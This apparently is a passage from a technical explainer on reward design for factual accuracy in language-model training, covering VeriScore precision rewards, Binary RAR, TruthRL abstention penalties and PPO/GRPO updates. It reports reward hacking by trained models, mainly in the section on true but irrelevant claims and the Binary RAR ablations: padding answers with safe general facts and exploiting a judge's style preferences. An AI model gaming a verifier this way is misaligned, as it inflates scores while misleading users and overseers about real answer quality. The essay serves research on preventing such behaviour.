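*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, published by a team from Meta and the University of Washington in 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses F/(T + 1) in online training. The full reward has three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + a · log(1 + F) + b · W

The logarithm rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds a smaller bonus. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b control how much detail and relevance count. The model being trained has to write its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own markers, and a response that breaks this format gets a reward of −1. The verifier checks only the answer.

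The precision term contains a small bonus for length. Amatya and colleagues point out that, at equal precision, F/(T + 1) rises with the number of claims. One supported claim out of one earns 0.5, ten out of ten earn 0.91 and fifty out of fifty earn 0.98. The detail term adds to this bonus. In the example with 20 of 29 claims supported, using natural logarithms, a weight of 0.01 lowers the requirement for the next claim from 0.67 to 0.66, and a weight of 0.1 lowers it to 0.58.

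The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. The Meta team cut the average to less than five seconds by rewriting it to run extraction, searching and judging in parallel. Training used about 4,000 questions with four sampled answers each. Checking those 16,000 answers one at a time would take about 22 days at the old speed and less than a day at the new one. Even so, the verifier needed 32 high-end graphics processors of its own.

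The team started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that already had ordinary preference training. They fine-tuned it on the most precise of ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, then trained it with a variant of GRPO. They tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. "Win rate" in the table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no change in overall quality.

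| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
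| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The main published result, a rise in precision from 45.0% to 68.1%, comes from the version with the detail weight set to zero. That model also made 23% more supported claims than the original, probably helped by the small length bonus in the precision term.

Training with DPO on the same kind of scores reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The team attributes the difference to both online training and the fuller reward. The DPO pairs were chosen for precision alone, and GRPO with only the precision term had a win rate of 43.5%. By that comparison, adding the relevance term accounts for 11 of the 17 points between DPO and the final model.

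The team judged human checking too expensive, so no people rated the answers. However, the final evaluation used the original VeriScore with different models from those used in training, which makes overfitting to one verifier less likely. Amatya and colleagues later retrained the method with about a tenth of the training steps and did not get comparable gains.

### True but irrelevant claims

In the third row of the table, precision and the number of supported claims were both far higher than before training, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers in 63% of comparisons. When the Meta team read the new answers, they found many general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question.

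In an early experiment, a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had no specific details about his work, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on precision and detail because the verifier found plenty of support for these facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* points out that, in the extreme case, a model could recite the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question.

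The threshold for an extra claim explains why this strategy works. A general fact about immigration law is almost certain to be supported, so it meets the threshold under every graded formula in the earlier table, while a specific fact about Wildes is riskier. Padding may also explain an odd ablation result. A detail weight of 0.01 barely changes how much risk is worthwhile, but the version that used it made eight more supported claims per answer and was also more precise. Adding safe, general claims would increase both the number of supported claims and precision.

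The relevance term reduces the reward for padding but doesn't rule padding out. In the example of 20 supported claims out of 29, if padding turns a win against the original model into a loss, the answer loses 0.1 points at a weight of 0.1. Adding 13 claims that are certain to pass raises F/(T + 1) from 0.667 to 0.767, just enough to offset that loss. The relevance judge gives only a win or a loss, so an answer that would lose anyway can add padding without lowering its relevance score.

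Padding is also common in models that never trained on this reward. Amatya and colleagues used a language model to find supported claims that didn't address the prompt. About two fifths of the biographies from models that answered at length contained at least one such claim. Excluding these claims lowered precision on biographies from 35.1% to 28.3% for the original Llama model, and from 34.2% to 30.1% for the model they briefly retrained with the Meta method. The reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims, but the brief training had not made the problem worse. Human checkers disagreed with many of the language model's exclusions, which were too strict, so the true drops are probably smaller.

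Another solution is to decide in advance which facts count. For each question, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* samples eight answers from the model before training, extracts their claims and checks them against Wikipedia. It keeps the supported claims and removes duplicates and unimportant items. During training, the model earns reward for the share of this checklist that its answer covers correctly. For a question about Leon Wildes, facts about immigration law would earn no recall reward unless they were on the checklist.

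A checklist can't cover everything an answer might contain, so a small model also estimates how likely each claim is to be true. All the document searches take place before training, which greatly reduces the computation the reward needs. In the team's experiments, training on FActScore alone raised precision but lowered recall, and the combined reward gave a better balance. However, a relevant fact missing from all eight sampled answers earns no recall reward, even if the model later produces it.

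### Returning to one verdict

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, returned to giving the whole answer a single score. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

Checking that the documents don't contradict a claim is a weaker standard than checking that they support it. In the museum example, the claim about a café would pass because the leaflet doesn't mention one, but the wrong opening time would fail. The verifier's instructions allow additional information that the documents don't contradict, and leaving something out never counts as an error. The reward therefore works only if the documents cover the subject well enough to contradict false claims.

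The team collected those documents before training. They took real requests from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with OpenAI models, keeping only those whose replies contained checkable facts. They used each recorded reply as a search query and saved up to ten web pages, discarding the request if they found fewer than three. During training, a simple keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B compares them with the whole answer in one pass. Skipping claim extraction made the verifier two to four times as fast as the team's version of VeriScore.

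Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO and compared Binary RAR with a reward based on VeriScore. The hallucination rate, measured on biographies and WildHallucinations, is the share of claims that retrieved evidence does not support. WildHallucinations is a set of questions about people, places and other things that real users ask about. AlpacaEval is a general test in which a language model judges how often a model's answers beat a competitor's, with a correction for length.

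| | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: hallucination rate, biographies | 76.2 | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B: hallucination rate, WildHallucinations | 47.6 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B: average hallucination rate | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-8B: AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B: average hallucination rate | 66.2 | 46.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B: AlpacaEval | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |

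For the larger model, the two rewards reduced hallucination by similar amounts but differed more in their effect on general quality. The VeriScore reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while Binary RAR lowered it by less than one point. For the smaller model, Binary RAR also reduced hallucination much more than the VeriScore reward did. The evaluation counts supported claims, much as the VeriScore reward does, so it did not favour Binary RAR.

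An additional claim can never raise an all-or-nothing reward, so answers shrank, as expected. The average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the missing claims were incorrect. The KL penalty helped keep answers from shrinking further, because with a weaker penalty the model wrote answers too short to be useful. The model also learned to abstain on short factual questions.

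Chen and colleagues then tested which part of the design mattered, using three alternatives:

- One gave 1 if VeriScore was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It still lowered general quality, so a yes-or-no reward isn't enough by itself.
- Another used the share of claims that the documents did not contradict. The model learned to add correct but less relevant statements, so the weaker standard of evidence isn't enough either.
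- The last had the same verifier rate the whole answer from 0 to 10. The model exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles of writing, even though no claims were extracted.

The results suggest that the advantage comes from judging the answer as a whole, with no partial credit. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence raises a graded score slightly, but under Binary RAR it brings no gain and carries a small risk.

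### Comparing the two designs

Chen and colleagues conclude that graded rewards are prone to reward hacking and that a binary verdict is more robust. The Meta team's ablation supports the first conclusion, since training on precision alone lowered the win rate to 43.5%. In the same ablation, adding the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%, which makes it another remedy.

The Binary RAR experiments don't settle the question. Chen and colleagues describe no relevance term in their VeriScore reward, and they stopped that training run after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 to prevent further damage to general abilities. Their results therefore show an advantage over rewarding supported claims alone, which the Meta team had also found inadequate.

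Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide an outside comparison in *Only Say What You Know*. They trained several models with Binary RAR and with a graded VeriScore reward, citing the Meta team's work for the latter. The scores below are F1 averages over five question sets.

| | Before training | Graded VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
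| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points. The starting model matters much more. Both rewards helped Llama considerably, but neither produced a clear gain on the two smaller Qwen models, the ones Chen and colleagues had used.

Shorter answers are unlikely to explain the result for Qwen3-8B, although they could hide a fall in errors because F1 also gives credit for the number of supported claims. The average claim counts from the Binary RAR experiments, with K = 20, imply that the biography score should have risen from roughly 35 to 51, but Luo and colleagues measured 39.9 before training and 40.1 after it. Although the estimate is rough, because it relies on averages and the two teams extracted claims differently, the gap is large. However, Luo and colleagues used both rewards as baselines for their own new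 method, and researchers often tune baselines less carefully than their own systems.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues help separate the effect of the formula from that of the rest of the design. Their verifier checked each claim individually but gave a reward of 1 only if all of them passed. They used no KL penalty. To discourage empty answers, they subtracted up to 0.2 points when a language model judged that an answer contained little information, and another 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text.

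Answers still became shorter, and the effect on useful content depended on how accurate the model had been before training. On biographies, only 29% of Qwen3-4B's claims had been correct. One version of the training raised that to 76% and cut the number of claims per answer from 16.6 to 8.0. Multiplying the averages gives about five correct claims per answer before training and six after. On questions about a supplied document, 85% of the claims by another model, MiMo-7B, had already been correct. Training raised that to 94% but cut the number of claims from 14.2 to 5.4, so correct claims fell from about twelve to five. The nearly constant number of correct claims under Binary RAR may also be partly due to the biography test, where most of the original claims were wrong and the model had many errors to remove.

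Wang and colleagues tried two ways to restore the lost detail. The first rewarded an answer if a language model rated it more informative than the original model's answer. This did not increase the number of claims, possibly because the judge gave higher ratings to shorter, more accurate text. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer, whether or not they were correct. Answers grew longer, but they were less accurate than those from any other version on all three long-answer tests. The detail term in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* counts only supported claims, which may be why giving it a small weight lowered precision by just one point.

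They also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims. This raised claim accuracy slightly and the proportion of error-free answers even less. The choice between a graded and a binary score therefore made little difference to accuracy within one training setup, which fits the close F1 scores in the comparison by Luo and colleagues. Neither set of scores measures general quality, where Chen and colleagues saw the main damage from the graded reward. The Meta team's ablation suggests that a relevance term could have prevented some of that damage.

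## The penalty for a wrong or unsupported answer and the confidence it demands

When a claim-by-claim reward subtracts a fixed penalty for each unsupported claim, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being supported is above a certain threshold. The same rule applies to a whole answer when the question has one correct reply, such as the year Bellevue Hospital opened. The standard three-outcome reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer.

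Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Answering earns 1 with probability p and loses λ with probability 1 − p, so on average it earns

p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining always earns 0. Answering is the better choice when the expression above is positive, which means that p(1 + λ) must exceed λ, or

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. The table's last two columns give the average reward for answering when the model has a 60% or 85% chance of being correct.

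| Penalty λ | Answer threshold | Average reward at p = 0.6 | Average reward at p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −0.50 |

Increasing the penalty from 0 to 1 raises the confidence threshold from 0% to 50%, while increasing it from 4 to 9 raises the threshold by only ten percentage points.

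Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 95% chance of getting each of 60 easy ones right and a 40% chance of getting each of 40 hard ones right. If it answers everything, it gets 73 right and 27 wrong on average. If it abstains on the hard questions, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ. Answering everything therefore scores 73 when λ is 0, compared with 57 for abstaining on the hard questions. The scores are 46 and 54 when λ is 1, and −170 and 30 when λ is 9.

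Here p is how often answers of that kind are correct, however confident they sound. If a model answers questions about obscure hospitals correctly 40% of the time, those answers lose 0.2 points on average at λ = 1, and training favours abstaining on such questions. To benefit, the model must tell those questions apart from the ones it usually gets right. Otherwise it can only answer more or less often on all questions.

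### When a wrong answer costs nothing

With λ = 0, the threshold is zero, as in the school exam where guessing is always better than leaving a blank. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any question with a finite list of possible answers, since at least one of them must have some chance of being correct.

Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how the penalty affects rankings. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. By accuracy alone, o4-mini was better. With a penalty of λ = 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini scores −0.05 and o4-mini scores −0.56. Any penalty above about 0.08 puts GPT-5-mini ahead.

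When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini, the newer model, got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower on accuracy because it had abstained on questions where a guess would sometimes have been right.

### Other reward scales

Developers don't always use 1 and 0 for the first two outcomes. Let c be the reward for a correct answer, a for abstaining and w for a wrong answer, with c greater than w. Answering is better when pc + (1 − p)w is greater than a, which gives

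p > (a − w)/(c − w)

Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged. Any such reward with c greater than a therefore has an equivalent penalty on the standard scale:

λ = (a − w)/(c − a)

The numerator is what the model loses by being wrong instead of abstaining, and the denominator is what it gains by being right instead of abstaining.

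In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with two rewards. The binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The ternary reward is the same except that it gives 0 for abstaining.

| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answer threshold | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL, binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
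| TruthRL, ternary | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Reward that also pays for abstaining | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no finite value |

The binary version of TruthRL penalizes wrong answers, but it encourages guessing as strongly as plain accuracy does because it penalizes abstaining equally. Binary RAR, the all-or-nothing reward that Chen and colleagues tested, has no negative values but has the highest confidence threshold in the table. An abstention contains nothing for the retrieved documents to contradict, so it earns the full reward of 1. An answer can earn at most 1, so any risk of contradiction makes its expected reward lower than that of abstaining.

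Binary RAR by itself therefore gives the model no incentive to answer. The KL penalty provides one, because the reference model usually answers and a model that always abstained would diverge far from it. More generally, the formula gives the exact confidence threshold only when nothing else affects the reward. If the reference model answers nearly everything, a KL penalty will tend to keep the trained model answering even when its confidence is below the threshold.

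People often call these penalties asymmetric, which can mean either of two things. Whenever λ is above 0, a wrong answer scores lower than no answer. Only when λ is above 1 does a wrong answer lose more points than a correct one gains. At λ = 1, as in the ternary version of TruthRL, one correct answer cancels one wrong one. At λ = 9, a model needs nine correct answers to offset one wrong one.

### Unsupported answers that are true

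So far p has been the probability that an answer is correct, but a verifier that looks for evidence measures whether it finds support for the answer. Such a verifier would penalize the museum chatbot for mentioning a real café that the leaflet omits, and would give it a point for repeating the leaflet's outdated closing time.

The effect on the threshold depends on how often the verifier makes each kind of mistake. Let s be the share of true answers for which it finds support, and f the share of false answers that it passes anyway. An answer with probability p of being true passes with probability ps + (1 − p)f. Writing t for the usual threshold λ/(1 + λ), answering pays when

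p > (t − f)/(s − f)

provided that s is greater than f. Suppose the verifier never passes a false answer but finds support for only 80% of true ones. With λ = 1, the model then needs a 63% chance of being right instead of 50%. With λ = 3, it needs 94% instead of 75%. With λ = 4, even a certain answer only breaks even, and with λ = 9 the model does best to abstain on everything.

Real gaps in the evidence can be wider than that, as rechecking the biography claims against Wikipedia showed. If a verifier found support for only 40% of true claims, every claim would have a negative expected reward at λ = 1, because even a claim known to be true would average 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. In practice, s is high for well-documented facts and low for obscure ones, so the penalty pushes the model towards claims the documents cover, and a larger λ strengthens this effect.

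A verifier that passes false answers lowers the required confidence. If it passes every true answer and 30% of false ones, an answer needs only a 64% chance of being right when λ = 3. Binary RAR has this weakness wherever its documents contain little relevant information.

Whether to penalise unsupported statements depends on the task. A summary should contain only what the article supports, so penalising an added detail makes sense even if the detail is true. But someone asking when a hospital opened wants the correct year, and penalising that answer because a search found no evidence for it teaches the model to withhold correct answers. For such questions, a developer can compare the answer with a known correct one, as TruthRL does, or penalise an answer less for lacking evidence than for contradicting it.

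### From exam marking to model training

Examiners have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list exams that do this or once did, or that give equivalent partial credit for blanks, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the American Mathematics Competitions, and earlier versions of the US SAT, AP and GRE tests. Such penalties can be small. On a five-option question, deducting a quarter of a point gives a blind guess an expected score of zero, because 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0. The confidence threshold for answering is then 20%, so a student who can rule out even one option should guess.

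Kalai and colleagues trace the idea in engineering to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Such a system does best to answer only when its probability of being correct exceeds a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections.

By 2023, researchers were applying the idea to chatbots. In a talk that April, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that imitating example answers can teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he saw reinforcement learning as a way to teach it when. But OpenAI's reward model learned from rankings, which poorly indicate how much better or more correct one answer is than another. Setting a penalty requires that information, because the confidence a model needs before answering depends on the differences in reward between a correct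 answer, an abstention and a wrong answer.

A year later, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) described how a reward could have this effect on questions the model had never seen. As a question becomes less familiar, a model's reply moves towards a default learned in training. If the reward ranks uncertain replies above wrong ones, that default becomes an expression of uncertainty instead of a made-up fact.

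In September 2025, the preprint by Kalai and colleagues turned the formula around. Instead of starting from a penalty and working out the threshold, it starts from the desired threshold t and sets the penalty to

λ = t/(1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. For 75%, the formula gives 0.75/0.25, which is 3, but the preprint lists 2, which would correspond to a threshold of about 67%. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 uses 3.

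That version also shows that examiners can set the same threshold without deducting points, by awarding t for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting t from each reward and dividing by 1 − t restores the standard scale. Kalai and colleagues used this form in their main experiment because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of a point, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct.

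Kalai and colleagues mainly propose stating the confidence threshold in the question. No single penalty suits every use, since an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. OpenAI's guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but that ranking is compatible with every penalty λ above 0. If the question doesn't state the penalty, a model that often abstains will score best under some penalties and one that rarely abstains will score best under others. Stating it lets a model adjust how often it abstains, so one model can in principle score best under all of them. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to include these instructions because developers pay more attention to those benchmarks than to specialised hallucination tests.

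An experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 illustrated how scoring by accuracy alone can discourage abstention. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This simple safeguard lowered all four models' accuracy, from 49% to 42% in GPT-5's case, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard improved all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

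The four models abstained more often when the question stated a higher threshold, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all of them had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of the answers the model gave were correct.

Changing the confidence threshold stated in the prompt has little effect on how often smaller models abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the wording from Kalai and colleagues. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. A higher threshold should raise abstention or leave it unchanged, but with the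 extra line, going from 50% to 90% lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention was already high enough there to have little room to rise, but without the line the same change lowered it by 5.5 points.

The models' poor estimates of their own accuracy can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, and their decisions still barely depended on the threshold.

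Training on stated thresholds only partly helped. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, a threshold it had not been trained on, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%. A second version, trained on four thresholds and more examples, did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but at 75% it scored no better than a model that always abstained.

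A fixed penalty in the training reward avoids part of this difficulty. The same penalty applies to every question during training, so the model doesn't have to read a number and adjust to it.

### What TruthRL found

The fullest experiment on a fixed penalty is TruthRL (ICML 2026), by a team mainly from Meta and the University of Virginia. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions with known answers, using GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, each with and without retrieved documents.

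The table gives results for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents. "Wrong" is what Wei and colleagues call the hallucination rate. The last column is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the score at λ = 1.

| | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
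| Binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| Ternary reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |

The ternary reward cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct ones by 7.8 points. The binary reward produced even more correct answers but almost eliminated abstention, as expected with a confidence threshold of zero.

The ternary model's rate of correct answers was 3.7 points lower than the binary model's, and its rate of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower. If the two models differed only in when they abstained, about 16% of the ternary model's extra abstentions would have replaced correct answers. This figure is rough because the models were trained separately, but it is far below the 50% threshold, which suggests that the ternary model mostly abstained where it should. The ternary model is better if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

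On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the ternary version abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary version was wrong on nearly all of them. On questions that ask the model to compare two named things, however, most of the improvement came from additional correct answers. Wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%.

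The gain in accuracy was less general than the fall in errors. These are the averages over all four question sets:

| | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Wrong before (%) | Wrong after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 | 44.4 | 54.1 | 18.8 |
| Llama, without documents | 32.1 | 31.0 | 53.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 | 37.6 | 46.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen, without documents | 22.7 | 18.6 | 61.4 | 12.9 |

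Only Llama with documents gave more correct answers on average after training. In the other three settings, correct answers fell by between 1.0 and 4.1 points, while wrong answers fell by more than 30 points.

The trained models still answered too often on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. Their scores on it were slightly negative in all four settings, so always abstaining would have scored better. Without documents, Llama was right on only about a third of the MuSiQue questions it chose to answer. It had learned from CRAG when to abstain, and this carried over imperfectly to harder questions.

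A language model graded the answers, and the choice of grader made little difference to the main result. Across three graders, the share of wrong answers on CRAG ranged from 18.2% to 20.2%.

Wei and colleagues also tried adding a reward based on what the model didn't know before training. They sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown if none was correct. On those questions, abstaining earned 1 and any other reply −1. Adding this to the binary reward reduced wrong answers on CRAG from 39.5% to 30.6%, but adding it to the ternary reward raised them from 19.4% to 21.9% and lowered the share of correct answers. This is probably because the questions were labelled before training, so the reward still penalises answers that the model has since learned to get right. Extra rewards for reasoning quality did not generally improve on the simple version either.

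The last variation changed the reward for abstaining but kept the rewards at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. By the general formula, this changes the confidence threshold for answering.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Equivalent λ | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
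| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

As expected, abstention rose with the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 increased abstention by 9.7 points and reduced correct answers by 6.1 points, so about 63% of the newly withheld answers would have been right. That share falls between the two thresholds, as the theory predicts. The change from 0.25 to 0.50 fits the theory less well, because only about 13% of the newly withheld answers would have been right. The model with the lowest threshold had therefore been giving answers that were too risky even under its own reward.

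Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but they scored the models at λ = 1, the same trade-off that a reward of 0 trains for. At λ = 3, the model that earned 0.5 for abstaining scores higher than the one that earned 0, with 3.1 points compared to −1.6.

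## How PPO and GRPO turn the penalty into changed behaviour

The answer threshold shows which choice earns more reward on average. PPO and GRPO train the model towards that choice by comparing each reward with an estimate of the expected reward. They calculate this estimate differently, which affects how much the size of the penalty matters.

### One PPO update on a wrong answer

Suppose a user asks when Bellevue Hospital opened, and the model answers 1811 instead of 1736. The penalty λ is 3, and the KL penalty has strength β = 0.1. For simplicity, we treat the response as three tokens: "In", "1811" and the end-of-response marker.

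PPO first assigns a reward to each token. In the usual set-up, which *Back to Basics* (2024) describes, only the end marker receives the verifier's score, here −3. RLEF, which also trains with a network that predicts reward, puts its entailment reward there too. The other tokens receive only their share of the KL penalty. If the model is now twice as likely as the reference model to write "1811" at that point, and the probabilities of the other two tokens haven't changed, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, for "1811" and zero for the other two.

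Before each token, a value network, also called a critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, after subtracting the KL penalty. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic is often a small addition to the language model itself. If the model gets 60% of such questions right, a good estimate before the answer begins is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4, or −0.6. Suppose the estimate is −0.8 after "In" and drops to −2.0 after the wrong year.

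The advantage is the difference between what happened and what the value network predicted. There are two simple ways to calculate it:

| Token | Reward | Prediction before the token | Advantage from the full return | Advantage from one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In" | 0 | −0.6 | −2.47 | −0.20 |
| "1811" | −0.07 | −0.8 | −2.27 | −1.27 |
| End marker | −3 | −2.0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The full return is all the reward from a token onwards. The one-step method uses only the token's own reward plus the next prediction. PPO usually blends the two. The one-step method assigns most of the negative advantage to the wrong year, but only because the prediction dropped there. If the prediction had stayed at −0.8, the year would have an advantage of −0.07 and the end marker −2.20.

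Value networks do not reliably locate errors. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a value network's predictions along solutions to maths problems. The predictions fell when a solution reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that caused it. They were much more useful by the end of a solution. The calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, was 0.06 on a set of hard maths problems. It was 0.67 on SimpleQA's factual questions, though the network had been trained only on maths.

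Finally, PPO changes the model. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let A be its advantage. PPO tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. A negative advantage makes the token less likely. If ε is 0.2 and "1811" had a probability of 40%, this answer stops pushing the probability down once it falls below 32%. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO and similar algorithms commonly take one to four steps on a batch of answers before the model writes new ones.

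Clipping limits how fast the model changes by comparing it with itself at the start of the batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves in total from the reference model.

### Why the model has to try abstaining

Lowering the probability of "1811" raises that of other tokens, but this update doesn't favour "I don't know" over another wrong year. PPO can reinforce an abstention only after the model has written one. In the Bellevue example, an abstention would earn 0 when the value network predicted −0.6, so its advantage would be +0.6 and it would become more likely. On an easy question that the model gets right 95% of the time, the expected reward is 0.8, so abstaining would have an advantage of −0.8 and become less likely.

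GRPO also learns only from answers the model has written. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small IBM model, on competition maths. The prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" unless it was certain, but before training it did so only 0.03% of the time. The team sampled eight answers to each question, so only about one group of eight in 400 would contain an abstention.

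A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention −0.25, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right was above 37.5%. Training raised the model's accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the trained model never abstained. It had had almost no chance to learn that abstaining on the hardest questions would earn a higher reward.

Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned another copy of the model before reinforcement learning, using examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. This copy abstained on 39% of the questions, even though its reward for abstaining was lower, at −0.5. Wrong answers fell to 26%, but correct answers also fell, to 35%, well below the original model's accuracy.

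The warm-up was unnecessary on multiple-choice medical questions that listed "I don't know" as an option. The same model chose that option 6.6% of the time before training and 78% of the time after reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 for abstaining. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 0% and 78% is too large to be noise.

### What happens to a large penalty

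Raising λ from 3 to 9 makes the advantage of a wrong answer more negative but doesn't change the clipping limits. The first step on a batch can be larger, because ρ starts at 1 and clipping has no effect yet. In later steps, the answer no longer contributes to lowering the probability of "1811" once that probability is below 32%. With a larger penalty, the probability reaches this limit sooner, and the model may need several batches to respond fully.

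Many developers also rescale rewards or advantages across a batch so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, a step called whitening. This makes training more stable but weakens the effect of a large λ. Suppose 50% of the answers in a batch are right, 40% are wrong and 10% are abstentions. The table shows the reward differences after whitening, excluding the KL penalty.

| Penalty λ | Right answer minus abstention | Abstention minus wrong answer |
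|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 9 | 0.21 | 1.86 |

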